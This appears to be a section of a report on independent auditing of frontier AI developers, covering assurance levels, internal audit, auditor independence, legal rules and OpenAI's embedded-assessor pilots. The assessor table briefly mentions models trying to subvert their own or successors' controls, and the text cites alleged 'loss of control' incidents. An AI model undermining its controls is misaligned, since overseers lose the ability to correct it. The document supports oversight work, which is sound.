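At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests one system and relies on what the company says about the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor must base conclusions mainly on evidence they gather directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, reads its release checklists and decision records, and checks statistically that customers get the audited model. The auditor might conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying.

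At AAL-3, the auditor no longer relies on most of that trust. The auditor should be able to state that the company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. This requires accounting for the work of all the company's processors, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically difficult. The auditor would also need reliable evidence of what happened during the declared runs. Approximate replay can miss deliberate changes, exact replay has worked only for much smaller models, and nobody has built a cryptographic proof for training at frontier scale.

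The organizational requirements also go far beyond current practice. AAL-3 auditors would have continuous access to internal messages about safety and security and could examine any decision. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

At AAL-4, the auditor has to expect a rich and determined company to cheat. This level is meant to be enough to verify a treaty between rival countries. It would require several independently chosen audit teams, inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing, and probably government involvement. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. Attested hardware would have to work across a whole training cluster, which nobody has demonstrated at frontier scale.

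In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they said both dates were uncertain. Those dates now look optimistic, particularly for the evidence from training. Their more practical recommendation was to make AAL-1 the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

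### Internal audit and continuous monitoring

An internal audit department checks a company's controls and reports to its board, so that the managers whose work it examines can't suppress its findings. Such departments are standard in listed companies and banks. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that AI developers got independent assurance about their governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

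Internal auditors could read sensitive training records all year without taking them outside the company, but their employer pays their salaries and may decide their careers. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The specialists add expertise and credibility, and the company can limit which secrets each of them sees.

They also compare how quickly conclusions go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour expire fastest, because people discover new ways to misuse it and developers keep changing it. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who can approve or stop a release last longest. Major models have come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would often examine three releases at once, two of them probably already replaced. A company could reasonably check its governance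 once a year and its release records at every release.

Software can do much of the checking continuously. A program could compare the approval time with the launch time for all 800 changes in seconds, so the auditor wouldn't need to sample them for that test. It could also alert the auditor whenever a server loads a release that isn't on the approved list. The alerts should go straight to the auditor, since a manager who receives them first could decide not to pass some on.

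People would still have to judge whether a reviewer understood a change before approving it. Monitoring also covers only the systems connected to it, so somebody has to check regularly for unconnected servers.

### Perfect paperwork

One objection to process audits is that a company can have flawless paperwork and a dangerous product. The French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), for example, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and inspected it regularly, but PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

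In later litigation, a patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. An auditor could likewise check a model developer's training records against its cloud invoices, as when checking a claimed pause. EU law now also requires unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

These tests help when the paperwork is false, but not when a company accurately records every step of building a dangerous model. An auditor can check whether the company applied its own safety thresholds, but experts have to test the model and judge whether the thresholds were strict enough.

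Model tests have limits too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

### Who pays the auditor

The audited company usually pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep it happy. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting scandal. The fees don't prove that Andersen went easy on its client, since the auditors may simply have done poor work.

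An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

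Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. An AI scheme modelled on it should include random assignment and rechecking as well as a central fund.

Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and rules against shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. That body can find bad work, but it hasn't eliminated it. In its 2023 inspections, it found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits it reviewed. (It chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower.)

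An auditor's independence depends on more than money. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be invited back.

### Curated records

A developer might also show the auditor only the records that make it look good. Wirecard, a German payments company, deceived its auditor, EY, in this way for years. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY hadn't asked the Singaporean bank directly about the money.

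Wherever possible, an AI auditor should get evidence directly from outsiders, such as the cloud company or anyone who holds an earlier hash. Inside the company being audited, the auditor should choose which records to examine and ask for some at short notice.

Lawsuits and press reports can also show what is missing from the information a company gives its auditor. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but an auditor who received a much shorter list of incidents from the company would want to know why.

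None of this would reliably expose a careful fraud by senior managers, who could create a false record in advance and leave it where the auditor would look. AAL-4 is meant to rule out such fraud.

### Laws and the White House accord

European rules on audits leave companies a lot of choice. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how they manage the most serious risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that the Code doesn't specify whether employees or outsiders do this work. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to those already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. That requirement covers tests of models, so a developer could meet it without letting anyone examine its training records.

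California's SB 53 is weaker on this point. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose in their transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

Two other California bills deal with auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general license private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have a defence in some lawsuits. That defence could encourage developers to seek certification, but they would also have good reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct. A register would make it easier to trace a bad auditor's other clients, though registration alone wouldn't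 show that an auditor was competent.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. This wording lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator might only test models. CNBC notes that it was still unclear who would fund these outsiders, what access they would have or to whom they would report.

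### Embedded evaluators

The strongest promises came earlier that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same with "employee-like access". This was a big change for OpenAI. Less than a year earlier, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models.

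OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors, whose jobs differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Agreed claims, models and periods; pre-approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
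| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this access is valuable. Apollo will receive code, data and results from reinforcement-learning runs, including the models' reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An auditor would need these records to check what a grader saw. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it might be unfavourable.

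As thezvi points out, however, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That would be the main purpose of a process audit. Apollo's four months and its access to training records resemble AAL-2, but they apply to a handful of claims rather than the company's practices as a whole. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic may have gone further. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access, but doesn't give the terms, so the two programmes are hard to compare.

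The OpenAI pilots had barely begun by early December 2026. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, warned that OpenAI's limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, readers should at least be able to find out why. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the pilot's conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.
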